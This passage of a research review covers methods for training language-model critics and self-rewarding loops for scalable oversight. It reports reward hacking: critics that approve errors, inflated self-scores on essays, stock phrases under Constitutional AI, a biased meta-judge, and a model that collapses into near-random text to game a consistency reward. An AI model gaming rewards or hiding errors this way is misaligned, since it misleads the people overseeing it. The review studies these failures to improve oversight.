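| No self-validation | 56.0% | 37.2% |
| Problems from only two sources | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| Harder problems first | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Easier problems first | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| 75% right solutions | 55.1% | 38.1% |
| 25% right solutions | 56.6% | 41.0% |

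Training without self-validation left the F1 slightly lower than before training, so the filter seems to matter even though the model applies it on its own. Training on easier problems produced a model that was better at finding errors than training on harder ones did, perhaps because the model's critiques of easy problems are more reliable. Which of the seven models had written the solutions made little difference. Many of the differences are around one point, too small to support a firm ranking.

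The researchers also repeated the process, using each trained critic to write the next round's critiques. Both scores rose again in the second and third rounds. But the critic used correct solutions in every round, so this result doesn't show that a closed loop can keep improving.

### Whether SCRIT has external supervision

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote in the abstract of *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, the first version of the SCRIT paper, that the method "enables genuine self-evolution". They dropped this phrase from the revised abstract and limited the method to "domains with verifiable solutions" in the revised introduction, but they still describe the cycle as working without external supervision.

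Tang and colleagues acknowledge that SCRIT needs correct solutions, but argue that it still counts as scalable oversight because nobody has to supply correct critiques. This distinction is useful in practice because answer keys are much more common than expert critiques. But the method depends heavily on the solutions. In their own comparison, training without them raised F1 by about 0.9 points instead of 7.3.

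The answer key also came from models. The problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection whose solutions are not always right, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialist maths model with access to tools, solve the problems. They kept an answer if a separate reward model scored its solution highly enough. When people checked 100 of the selected answers, about 85% were right.

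SCRIT therefore needed very little human labour, but its critic learned from a model with stronger mathematical skills, the kind of dependence that Tang and colleagues set out to avoid. The errors in the key are also a problem. If an answer in the key is wrong, a right solution counts as wrong, and the critic has to find a fault in it by comparing it with a bad reference. The critic improved despite this, so the method can tolerate some wrong answers, but a developer working at the limit of what any model can solve would probably have a less accurate key.

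### Rewarding critiques for the refinements they produce

SCRIT's critic learned by imitating good critiques. With reinforcement learning, a critic can instead try several critiques and learn which ones work. Xie and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* to train CTRL, a critic of computer code. They kept the policy (the model that writes the programs) fixed and rewarded critiques that helped it correct its programs.

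The researchers behind *Critique-RL* first tried similar rewards in mathematics. Let $s$ be 1 if the policy's original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s'$ be the same for the refinement. They compared three rewards:

$$r_{\text{refine}} = s' \qquad r_{\Delta} = s' - s \qquad r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s=0,\ s'=1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } s=1,\ s'=1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s'=0 \end{cases}$$

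With $r_{\text{refine}}$ or $r_{\Delta}$, the critic became too cautious. The policy spoiled fewer right answers but did not correct many more wrong ones. These two rewards should behave alike, because they differ only by $s$, which the critique can't change. With $r_{\text{correction}}$, the critic became too aggressive, so the policy fixed more wrong answers and also spoiled more right ones. Each of the three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened them on the other.

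An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong. If it objects, the policy will fix a wrong answer 10% of the time and spoil a right one 30% of the time. If it approves, the answer stays the same. Under $r_{\text{refine}}$, objecting is worthwhile only when

$$0.1p > 0.3(1-p)$$

which means $p$ must be above 75%. The critic earns more by approving an answer that it thinks is 70% likely to be wrong, because the policy probably couldn't fix it anyway. Under $r_{\text{correction}}$, spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2, so the right-hand side becomes $0.06(1-p)$ and objecting is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 37.5%. An honest verdict would change at 50%. A reward based only on the refinement therefore trains the critic to predict how the policy will react, and its verdicts suffer.

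If the only goal is a better refinement, a critic does no harm by approving an error that the policy can't fix. For oversight this is a serious failure, because a person reading the critique wouldn't learn about the error.

*Critique-RL* addresses this in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. In the second, it receives $r_{\text{refine}}$ plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The policy and the critic start from the same base model, and the policy stays fixed throughout.

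The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). The first three columns give the accuracy of the policy's refinements. STaR is an older self-training method, used here to repeatedly fine-tune the critic on those of its own critiques that led to correct refinements.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Right verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
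| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| STaR | 54.1% | 80.5% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

The new rewards improved the critic's verdicts most. On AQuA, the two critics trained only by imitation made the policy worse, and Critique-RL improved it by only 2.4 points. When the researchers told the system which original answers were already right, accuracy rose from about 66% to 78%, so wrong verdicts were still lowering accuracy considerably.

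Tests with a 3-billion-parameter model suggest that the verdict reward matters more than the order of the stages. Accuracy on MATH was 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% without the first stage, and 46.1% with CTRL. Dropping the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage reduced accuracy to 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%. Running both stages a second time raised the full method's accuracy to 51.0%.

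A developer could also use the answer key to train the policy directly. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.5% after SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself. Critique-RL's 58.4% is only slightly better than SCoRe's score, but its critic can also review the work of other policies. Critique-RL's score does not seem to come just from extra attempts, because a majority vote among 12 answers from the directly trained policy reached 56.8%.

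### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) calls it reward noise when a critique with a mistaken argument gets the same reward as a sound one because both reach the right verdict. It explores sampling several refinements from each critique and rewarding the critique by how many are correct. A critique with a false argument should lead to fewer correct refinements, but the policy's own abilities again become a source of error.

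An example that Yang and colleagues present as a success shows the problem. The question asks for four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. A solution calls the first integer $x$, writes the sum as $4x + 12 = y^2$, and claims that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues mark this step as wrong, and their trained critic also rejects it, arguing that $y$ only has to be even.

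That objection is mistaken. If $y$ is 8, for instance, then $x$ is 13, but the problem requires $x$ to be even. This means $y$ must be twice an odd number, so $y-2$ and $y+2$ are both divisible by 4. The solution doesn't justify its claim properly, but the claim is true. A reward that checked only the number of the first wrong step would have reinforced a false argument.

Critiques that lead to good refinements may usually have better reasoning. *Critique-RL* used GPT-4o to grade 600 critiques that had turned wrong answers into right ones, giving it the correct solutions for comparison. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. But the sample contained only successes, so it does not show how often critiques with right verdicts are bad.

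### A critic trained against planted errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used a model to plant errors, but made the errors adapt to the critic. In their method, *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play against each other. One, the "sneaky generator", changes a correct step in a maths solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judges the step.

Before the game counts, the researchers check that the altered step is wrong. A solver model finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers use the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This check needs only the final answer, so no person has to label the step. It is imperfect, because a correct but confusing step could also make the solver fail every time.

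The winner of each round earns +1 and the loser −1. The critic wins by detecting the generator's error. The generator wins only if the error damages the solver's result and the critic misses it. The critic also sees correct steps, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

Before self-play, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched PRM800K's human labels. A reasoning model had written these critiques, and GPT-4 had shortened them. They also trained the generator on 13,000 examples from GPT-4, again based on PRM800K. The two rounds of self-play then needed no new human labels.

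The table gives the average of the critic's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 50%. DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Distilled R1 (7B) | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| SPC before self-play | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
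| SPC after round 1 | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| SPC after round 2 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

On PRM800K, fine-tuning on labelled examples improved the critic's score by 18.2 points, and self-play added another 4.8. On DeltaBench, which uses reasoning models' solutions, self-play raised the critic's accuracy on right steps from 45.9% to 68.2%, but the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, a loss that the average score doesn't show.

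The game works only if neither side is too strong. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic just 13.2% of the time, and training on games between these two lowered the critic's score on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then matched the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and retrained the original critic on data from both rounds to produce the round 2 critic in the table. Choosing opponents this way worked once, but the paper does not show that improvement would continue for many rounds.

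The generator also needed the solver's results in its training. With them, the share of its altered steps that made the solver fail rose from 21.5% at the start to 33.6% after two rounds, compared with only 12.1% without them. This may help explain why SPC's planted errors were useful and SCRIT's were not, since SCRIT had no comparable way to reward the model for harder errors. The comparison is only suggestive because the projects used different models and tests.

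Chen and colleagues also used the critic while other models solved problems. If the critic rejected a step, the model rewrote it, up to five times. On 500 problems from MATH, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0% to 54.5% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 78.0% to 83.0%. A simple vote among five solutions, without the critic, reached 55.6% and 82.0%. Combining the critic with voting worked better than either alone, reaching 62.8% and 85.2%.

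### When a critic goes stale

Most critics train on a fixed set of answers and then stop learning. If the policy keeps training, it will stop making some of the errors the critic learned to find and may start making others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, call this mismatch critic staleness. Their method, ECHO, updates the critic and the policy together.

They tested it on agents (models that act over many steps) in four environments: a simulated online shop (WebShop), text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require repeated searches (DeepSearch). The policy attempts a task and receives the environment's official score. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The policy then makes a new attempt after reading each critique. GRPO trains the policy on the scores of these new attempts,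 and trains the critic on how much each critique improved the score.

If the first attempt scores $s_o$ and the new one scores $s_r$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

$$r_c = \ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is 0.1. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. The critic therefore has a reason to look for the small faults that remain in good attempts. With a plain difference in scores as the reward, the 4-billion-parameter model's result fell from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on SciWorld.

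Li and colleagues compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO, which has no critic, and with a version of ECHO whose critic never changes:

| Environment and model | No critic | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 4B | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| WebShop, 7B | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| SciWorld, 4B | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| SciWorld, 7B | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
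| DeepSearch, 4B | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| DeepSearch, 7B | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

The frozen critic was worse than ECHO every time, and in three cases it was worse than having no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy followed outdated or irrelevant advice. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of staleness. The frozen critic appears to be the starting model, which had never been trained as a critic for these tasks, so its advice may have been bad from the beginning rather than become outdated. A clearer test would be to train a critic alongside the early policy, freeze the critic, and see whether it becomes less useful as the policy keeps training.

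Other evidence supports the idea more directly. On WebShop, training with the frozen critic went well at first and then slowed. The policy's failures also changed during training, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagnoses of failed attempts. ECHO's critic changed too, with general advice falling from 62% of its WebShop critiques early in training to 9% late in training, while critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

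A frozen critic is not always a problem. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a trained critic judged ideas for machine-learning algorithms, and its scores were the policy's only reward, with no real experiments during the policy's training. The critic stayed frozen for up to 160 training steps, while the policy's results on clustering and graph generation generally kept improving. Unlike ECHO's frozen critic, this one had already learned its task. It also gave scores instead of advice, so the policy had no outdated advice to follow.

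*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives another reason to keep updating a critic. The policy's ability to use feedback changes, so it may start to benefit from advice that was once too difficult to follow and stop needing advice that once helped. The paper's method updates the critic and the policy in turn, on tasks without checkable answers.

ECHO does little to test whether a critic can detect failure, because its critic always sees the official score and is told to accept it as correct. If the score is perfect, the critic returns "none". Otherwise, it only has to explain why the attempt fell short, so it has no opportunity to approve a bad one. Li and colleagues also warn that if the score is biased, both models may learn to exploit the bias.

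### Gains on the model's own answers and on harder questions

SCRIT's gain almost disappeared on the base model's own solutions. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 62.9%, and most of that came from MMLU-STEM, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points. On the five maths datasets the average change was about 0.2 points, and on MATH accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.5%. These figures compare the critic before and after training, so they don't show whether its corrections were better than the original solutions.

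*Critique-RL* did much better with a policy and a critic that started from the same model. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter policy's refinements were 12.7 points more accurate than its first answers. The critic was trained on answers from the policy it would later review, while SCRIT's critic was trained only on other models' solutions, which may explain some of the difference. But the policy in *Critique-RL* was also much weaker. More than half of its first answers on MATH were wrong, so the critic had more errors to find, and no experiment here separates the two explanations.

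The gains were small with stronger policies. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained with Critique-RL raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%. It raised the accuracy of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 from 84.6% to 86.6%, compared with 85.6% for a critic trained only on examples.

Results on AIME, a difficult competition for school students, show how easily critics return to rubber-stamping on harder problems. On the 2025 problems, the policy was right 6.67% of the time. A critic trained only on examples also gave the right verdict 6.67% of the time, the score it would get by approving everything. Critique-RL raised the critic's accuracy to 30.1%, but a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 93.3%, so the trained critic failed to reject at least two thirds of the wrong answers. The policy's accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

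The same calculation makes other results look less impressive. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions from several subjects, the distilled R1 model was right 21.6% of the time, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78.4% of the time. The critic trained on examples was right 24.4% of the time, and Critique-RL 51.1%. Refinement still raised accuracy to 30.4% with Critique-RL, but it also raised it to 29.8% with the critic trained on examples, so better verdicts contributed very little.

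### Gains outside mathematics

On the half-and-half set, SCRIT's mathematical training raised average accuracy on the three science datasets from 52.8% to 61.4%. The average rose mainly because of MMLU-STEM, while accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, fell from 31.1% to 29.5%. The average is therefore weaker evidence of better scientific criticism than it appears. Training on 10,000 critiques of science problems instead raised the average to 67.4%.

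In programming, test suites can replace an answer key. Xie and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 106.1% on difficult coding benchmarks when CTRL critiqued programs over several rounds. A relative gain this large can come from a low starting score, as in a rise from 10% to 20.6%. CTRL's critic also helped policies stronger than the one it had trained with.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) applies a similar approach to whole runs by coding agents. Its model reads a run and predicts whether the result will pass the unit tests. It earns +1 for a right prediction and −1 for any other output. About 9% of the training data include written reasoning for the model to imitate, and the rest need only the test results. Because predictions are scored against the tests, a run that passes inadequate tests counts as good work. The reward also doesn't check the model's explanation. DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses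 a related difficulty with mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key.

*Critique-RL* also tests its method on news summarization, a task with no answer key. A reward model scored the summaries, and the critic learned to predict those scores and suggest improvements. The critic's average prediction error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a scale from 1 to 10. Summaries refined with the trained critic scored 20.8, compared with 19.9 with an untrained critic and 19.7 without a critic. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so these results don't show whether the summaries got better or only scored higher on that particular model.

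## Training with critiques where there is no answer key

There is no answer key for whether a story is moving, a refusal is tactful or a research plan is sensible, so a developer training on critiques of such work needs another way to tell good critiques from bad ones. Projects since 2022 have tried written principles, human rankings, a larger model's scores and the model's own scores. Several describe their methods as working without human feedback, though each of these still relied on some human input.

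### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained models at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels showing which answers were harmful. They started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then give the model a prewritten instruction to identify ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique, noting that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then instruct it to rewrite its answer, and the new version advises against the hacking.

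The instructions expressed 16 principles, the "constitution" of the title. For each of about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the model critiqued and revised its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

The next stage was RLHF, but with a model judging harm instead of people. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt, and a feedback model chose the one that better fit a principle. A reward model learned from these choices and from human choices about helpfulness. This stage used no critiques, although in one version the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing.

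Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

The method removed only the human labelling of harm. People still wrote the principles, some sample critiques and over 42,000 of the provocative prompts, and they made about 135,000 comparisons of which answer was more helpful.

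The critiques may have added little in larger models. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. When models revised their answers without writing a critique first, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though an inaccurate critique does little to explain a good revision.

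Too much training against the reward model led to a mild form of reward hacking, in which the assistant became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did making the feedback model's preferences less extreme. The feedback model was nearly always certain when it reasoned before choosing, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) mentions other drawbacks of the method, including lower helpfulness and a case where the extra synthetic data caused a small model, Llama 3 8B, to collapse.

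### Models that score their own answers

Bai and colleagues used a fixed reward model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead had the policy score its own answers in the loop introduced earlier, so that the scoring could improve along with the policy. The policy, Meta's Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. DPO then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest.

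The researchers began the loop by fine-tuning the model on 3,200 instructions with answers that people had written and ranked highly, along with 1,630 examples of scoring. The model itself wrote the reasoning and scores in these scoring examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

These scoring examples, which came from human rankings, account for about four fifths of the judge's improvement. They raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of the self-reward loop then raised it to 81.7%.

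The answers improved more, with the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rising from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds. However, the average answer also more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers also preferred the later versions when they compared answers without knowing which model had written them, but they checked only 50 instructions. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all. The researchers think their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, as one would expect from a closed loop.

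*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for the judge. The same model writes answers, scores them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own judgements of the same answer. DPO trains it on its preferred judgements as well as its preferred answers. To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the highest-scoring answers.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had instruction training, and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' human-ranked scoring data. Four rounds of the loop raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of everyday requests that adjusts for answer length. The same loop without the meta-judge raised it to 35.5%, so most of the gain did not require the extra level of judging.

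The meta-judge soon became biased toward judgements with higher scores. It preferred the higher-scoring judgement 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

It is unclear how much better the judge became. When the model picked its best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 64.5% of the time after four rounds, compared with 64.4% for the loop without a meta-judge. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked, agreement was 57.4% with the meta-judge and 53.0% without it, but the original model had already scored 56.0%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last in later rounds.

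In Critic-RM (2024), Yu and colleagues made self-generated critiques part of the reward model. A model writes several critiques of each answer, and a filter keeps those whose scores agree with human preference labels. The reward model then learns both to write critiques and to predict preferences. Preference labels are also the main human input in ordinary RLHF, and Critic-RM is designed to extract more information from them.

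Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, explain why this might work. Reward models quickly overfit to superficial features of their training data, and a critique directs them to qualities such as correctness and instruction following. High-quality critiques from language models made the reward models more accurate and reduced the number of human labels needed. Developers have since trained released models with related methods, including a self-critique reward for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

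### Rewarding critiques that the policy can use

A good critique may still be useless to a policy that cannot act on it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark covering many kinds of writing. They replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters, keeping the first answer and the policy fixed. In separate tests, they kept the critique fixed and had a larger model write the revision. The table gives the range of average changes on a 10-point scale.

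| Change | Quality of the critique | How well the revision followed it | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger model revising | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques higher, and the revisions were slightly better in all five comparisons. But in two cases the policy followed the larger critic's advice less closely.

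One example involved a martial-arts story about calligraphy. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the policy made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge preferred this critique, but the policy adopted only isolated parts of it. Kim and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

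Their training method, TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), rewards a critique according to what the policy does with it. Both the critic and the policy start as Qwen3-8B, and each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes an answer, and the critic writes four critiques of it.
2. The policy revises the same answer four times, using a different critique each time.
3. A judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, answer, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the revision follows it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision are faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10.
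4. GRPO trains the critic on the overall scores.
5. The policy revises new answers with the updated critic's help. The judge compares each revision with the original, this time without seeing the critique, and DPO trains the policy on 2,000 pairs where the revision was better.

The judge needs both the critique and the revision because either can be misleading alone. A revision may improve for reasons unrelated to the critique, and a critique may sound sensible but require changes the policy can't make.

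After three rounds, the policy scored 76.72 out of 100 on WritingBench when answering without a critique, up from 72.33. The table compares this score with those of the same policy trained on revisions from other critics.

| Critic used to produce the training data | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 72.33 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 |
| Trained to write good critiques, ignoring the revision | 75.18 |
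| Trained to produce better revisions, ignoring the critique | 75.63 |
| Trained with TAISCORE, then fixed | 75.96 |
| Trained with TAISCORE and updated with the policy | 76.72 |

Training the policy with an untrained critic produced 3.08 points of the 4.39-point gain, though that critic was 15 times the size of the trained one. TAISCORE added about half a point, and updating the critic along with the policy added another 0.76. The researchers averaged scores over three sets of answers from each trained policy but did not report how much scores vary between training runs, so small differences between critics are uncertain. The full method also scored highest on the other two benchmarks, which cover long-form writing and research reports.

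The clearest evidence that the critiques mattered comes from a test run before the policy was trained. Rewriting an answer without a critique raised its score by 0.97 points, and using a generic critique raised it by 1.01. A TAISCORE critique written for a different answer raised it by only 0.55, while one written for the answer being revised raised it by 2.78. Rewriting alone could therefore account for about a third of the improvement, and the rest depended on advice specific to the answer.

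Critics also worked best with the policy they were trained with. A critic trained for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised Qwen3-8B's final score by 2.29 points, compared with 3.63 for a critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself. Critics trained for other policies did worse than the untrained 120-billion-parameter model. A developer who changes the policy may therefore need to retrain the critic.

The method depends on gpt-oss-120B, which scores the critiques, chooses the policy's training pairs and helped select the training prompts. Most of the outside information comes from this model, which is much larger than either the critic or the policy. To check its judgements, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the same revisions. The two judges shared a top choice on 89.5% of tasks, but that figure counts ties generously. When both scored one revision in a pair clearly higher than the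 other, they agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This check used critiques from the untrained critic. Reward hacking usually appears later, once a model has learned to produce outputs that the judge overrates, so agreement before training is weak evidence against it. A human evaluation of the trained policies gives better evidence. Three students compared answers to 50 prompts, and a majority preferred the TAISCORE policy to the original in 42 cases, with 3 losses and 5 ties. They also preferred the policy trained with an updated critic to the one trained with a fixed critic, by 36 to 5. The sample is small, but the results suggest that real quality rose along with the judge's scores.

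### A weaker model as the critic

TAISCORE uses a judge stronger than the policy, which would not be available when the policy is the most capable model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used a critic weaker than the policy. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as a missing condition or a boundary case to check, rather than solve the problem or give a verdict. The policy then uses its own knowledge to act on the hint.

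The first test involved no training. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 answered questions, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from the same family criticised the answers, and Phi-4 revised them. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the GPQA science questions. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-8B went from 43 to 45 correct answers on 60 AIME problems.

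Larger gains appeared when the policy had 16 attempts and only one had to be right. On GPQA Diamond, 90.4% of questions had at least one right answer with critiques, compared with 83.8% without. But each attempt with a critique uses two answers from the policy. With 8 critiqued attempts, which use 16 answers in total, 86.4% of questions had at least one right answer. On AIME, 8 critiqued attempts did slightly worse than 16 attempts without critiques, at 85.0% against 86.7%.

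Jin and colleagues did not test direct refinement, but another of their tests roughly indicates how much the critiques mattered. They reused bad critiques, where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, this removed the benefit entirely. On IFEval, with 16 attempts, accuracy was 90.8% with ordinary critiques, 88.0% with the bad ones and 77.8% with no revision. Much of the gain in instruction following may therefore have come from another chance to read the instructions.

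Their training method, on-policy critique distillation, teaches the policy to answer as if it had received a good critique. The policy writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each one, and the policy revises them. A critique enters the training data only if it passes two checks:

$$h = \mathbb{1}[\text{the revised answer is correct}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{the critique is relevant and useful}]$$

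The second check, which uses a rubric, is there because the policy might reach the right answer despite a vague or irrelevant critique. The formula does not require the original answer to have been wrong, so a critique of an already correct answer can also pass.

The first check needs labels. For the science questions, these come from an answer key. For instruction following, they come from some test of whether the response obeys the instructions, which a program can do for IFEval. The weak model does not need the right answer, but training requires a way to tell whether a revision is correct, so the method does not yet work where nobody can judge that. The critic for instruction following was also fine-tuned on up to 2,500 example responses.

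The policy then learns from a copy of itself that can see the critique. Let $x$ be the question, $f$ the critique, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the original answer before token $t$. For each token, training reduces

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

which measures how much the policy's predictions without the critique differ from those with it. To take an invented case, suppose the policy gives the word "however" a 10% probability at some point in its answer, but 40% after reading that it has missed a condition. Training raises the 10% towards 40%, so that the policy becomes more likely to consider the condition unprompted. After each round of training the policy writes new answers and the weak model writes new critiques.

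On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level at the end of training. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. The validation set had 121 questions, and the researchers report the peak without testing that version of the model on a separate set. They suggest that weak critiques give noisier guidance on problems that need several precise steps.

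### When scores rise and quality does not

A model judge can become less reliable even if nobody trains on its scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays, starting with 23 essays by real applicants. In each of five rounds, the judge gave written feedback and scores out of 10, and the author rewrote the essay. Human evaluators with a background in the humanities later scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing the other drafts.

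The judge and the human evaluators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores that stayed close to the human ones, so the way GPT-3.5 scores essays does not by itself explain the inflation.

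The gap between the judge and the human evaluators depended on how many earlier drafts the author and the judge each saw in their prompts. The gap was clear when both saw the same number, and larger with three drafts than with one, but it was not statistically significant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

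Giving the judge a different or fresh context is therefore an easy remedy, in line with the tests of self-attribution bias. It may not be enough for training, because the copy that saw one essay at a time had no influence on the edits, so the essays were never revised to raise its scores. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its later essays were rising, but the study did not include other models.

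Training makes the problem worse because the policy can change to suit the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a very simple reward based on a model's agreement with itself. They trained on maths problems without using the known answers, which they kept for measuring accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. Like training with self-generated critiques, this method depends on the model's own judgement, although it involves no critiques.

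On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of reinforcement learning with an answer key. On the largest and hardest set, accuracy at first rose just as fast as with the answer key, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept improving. The reward jumped at the point of collapse because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement.

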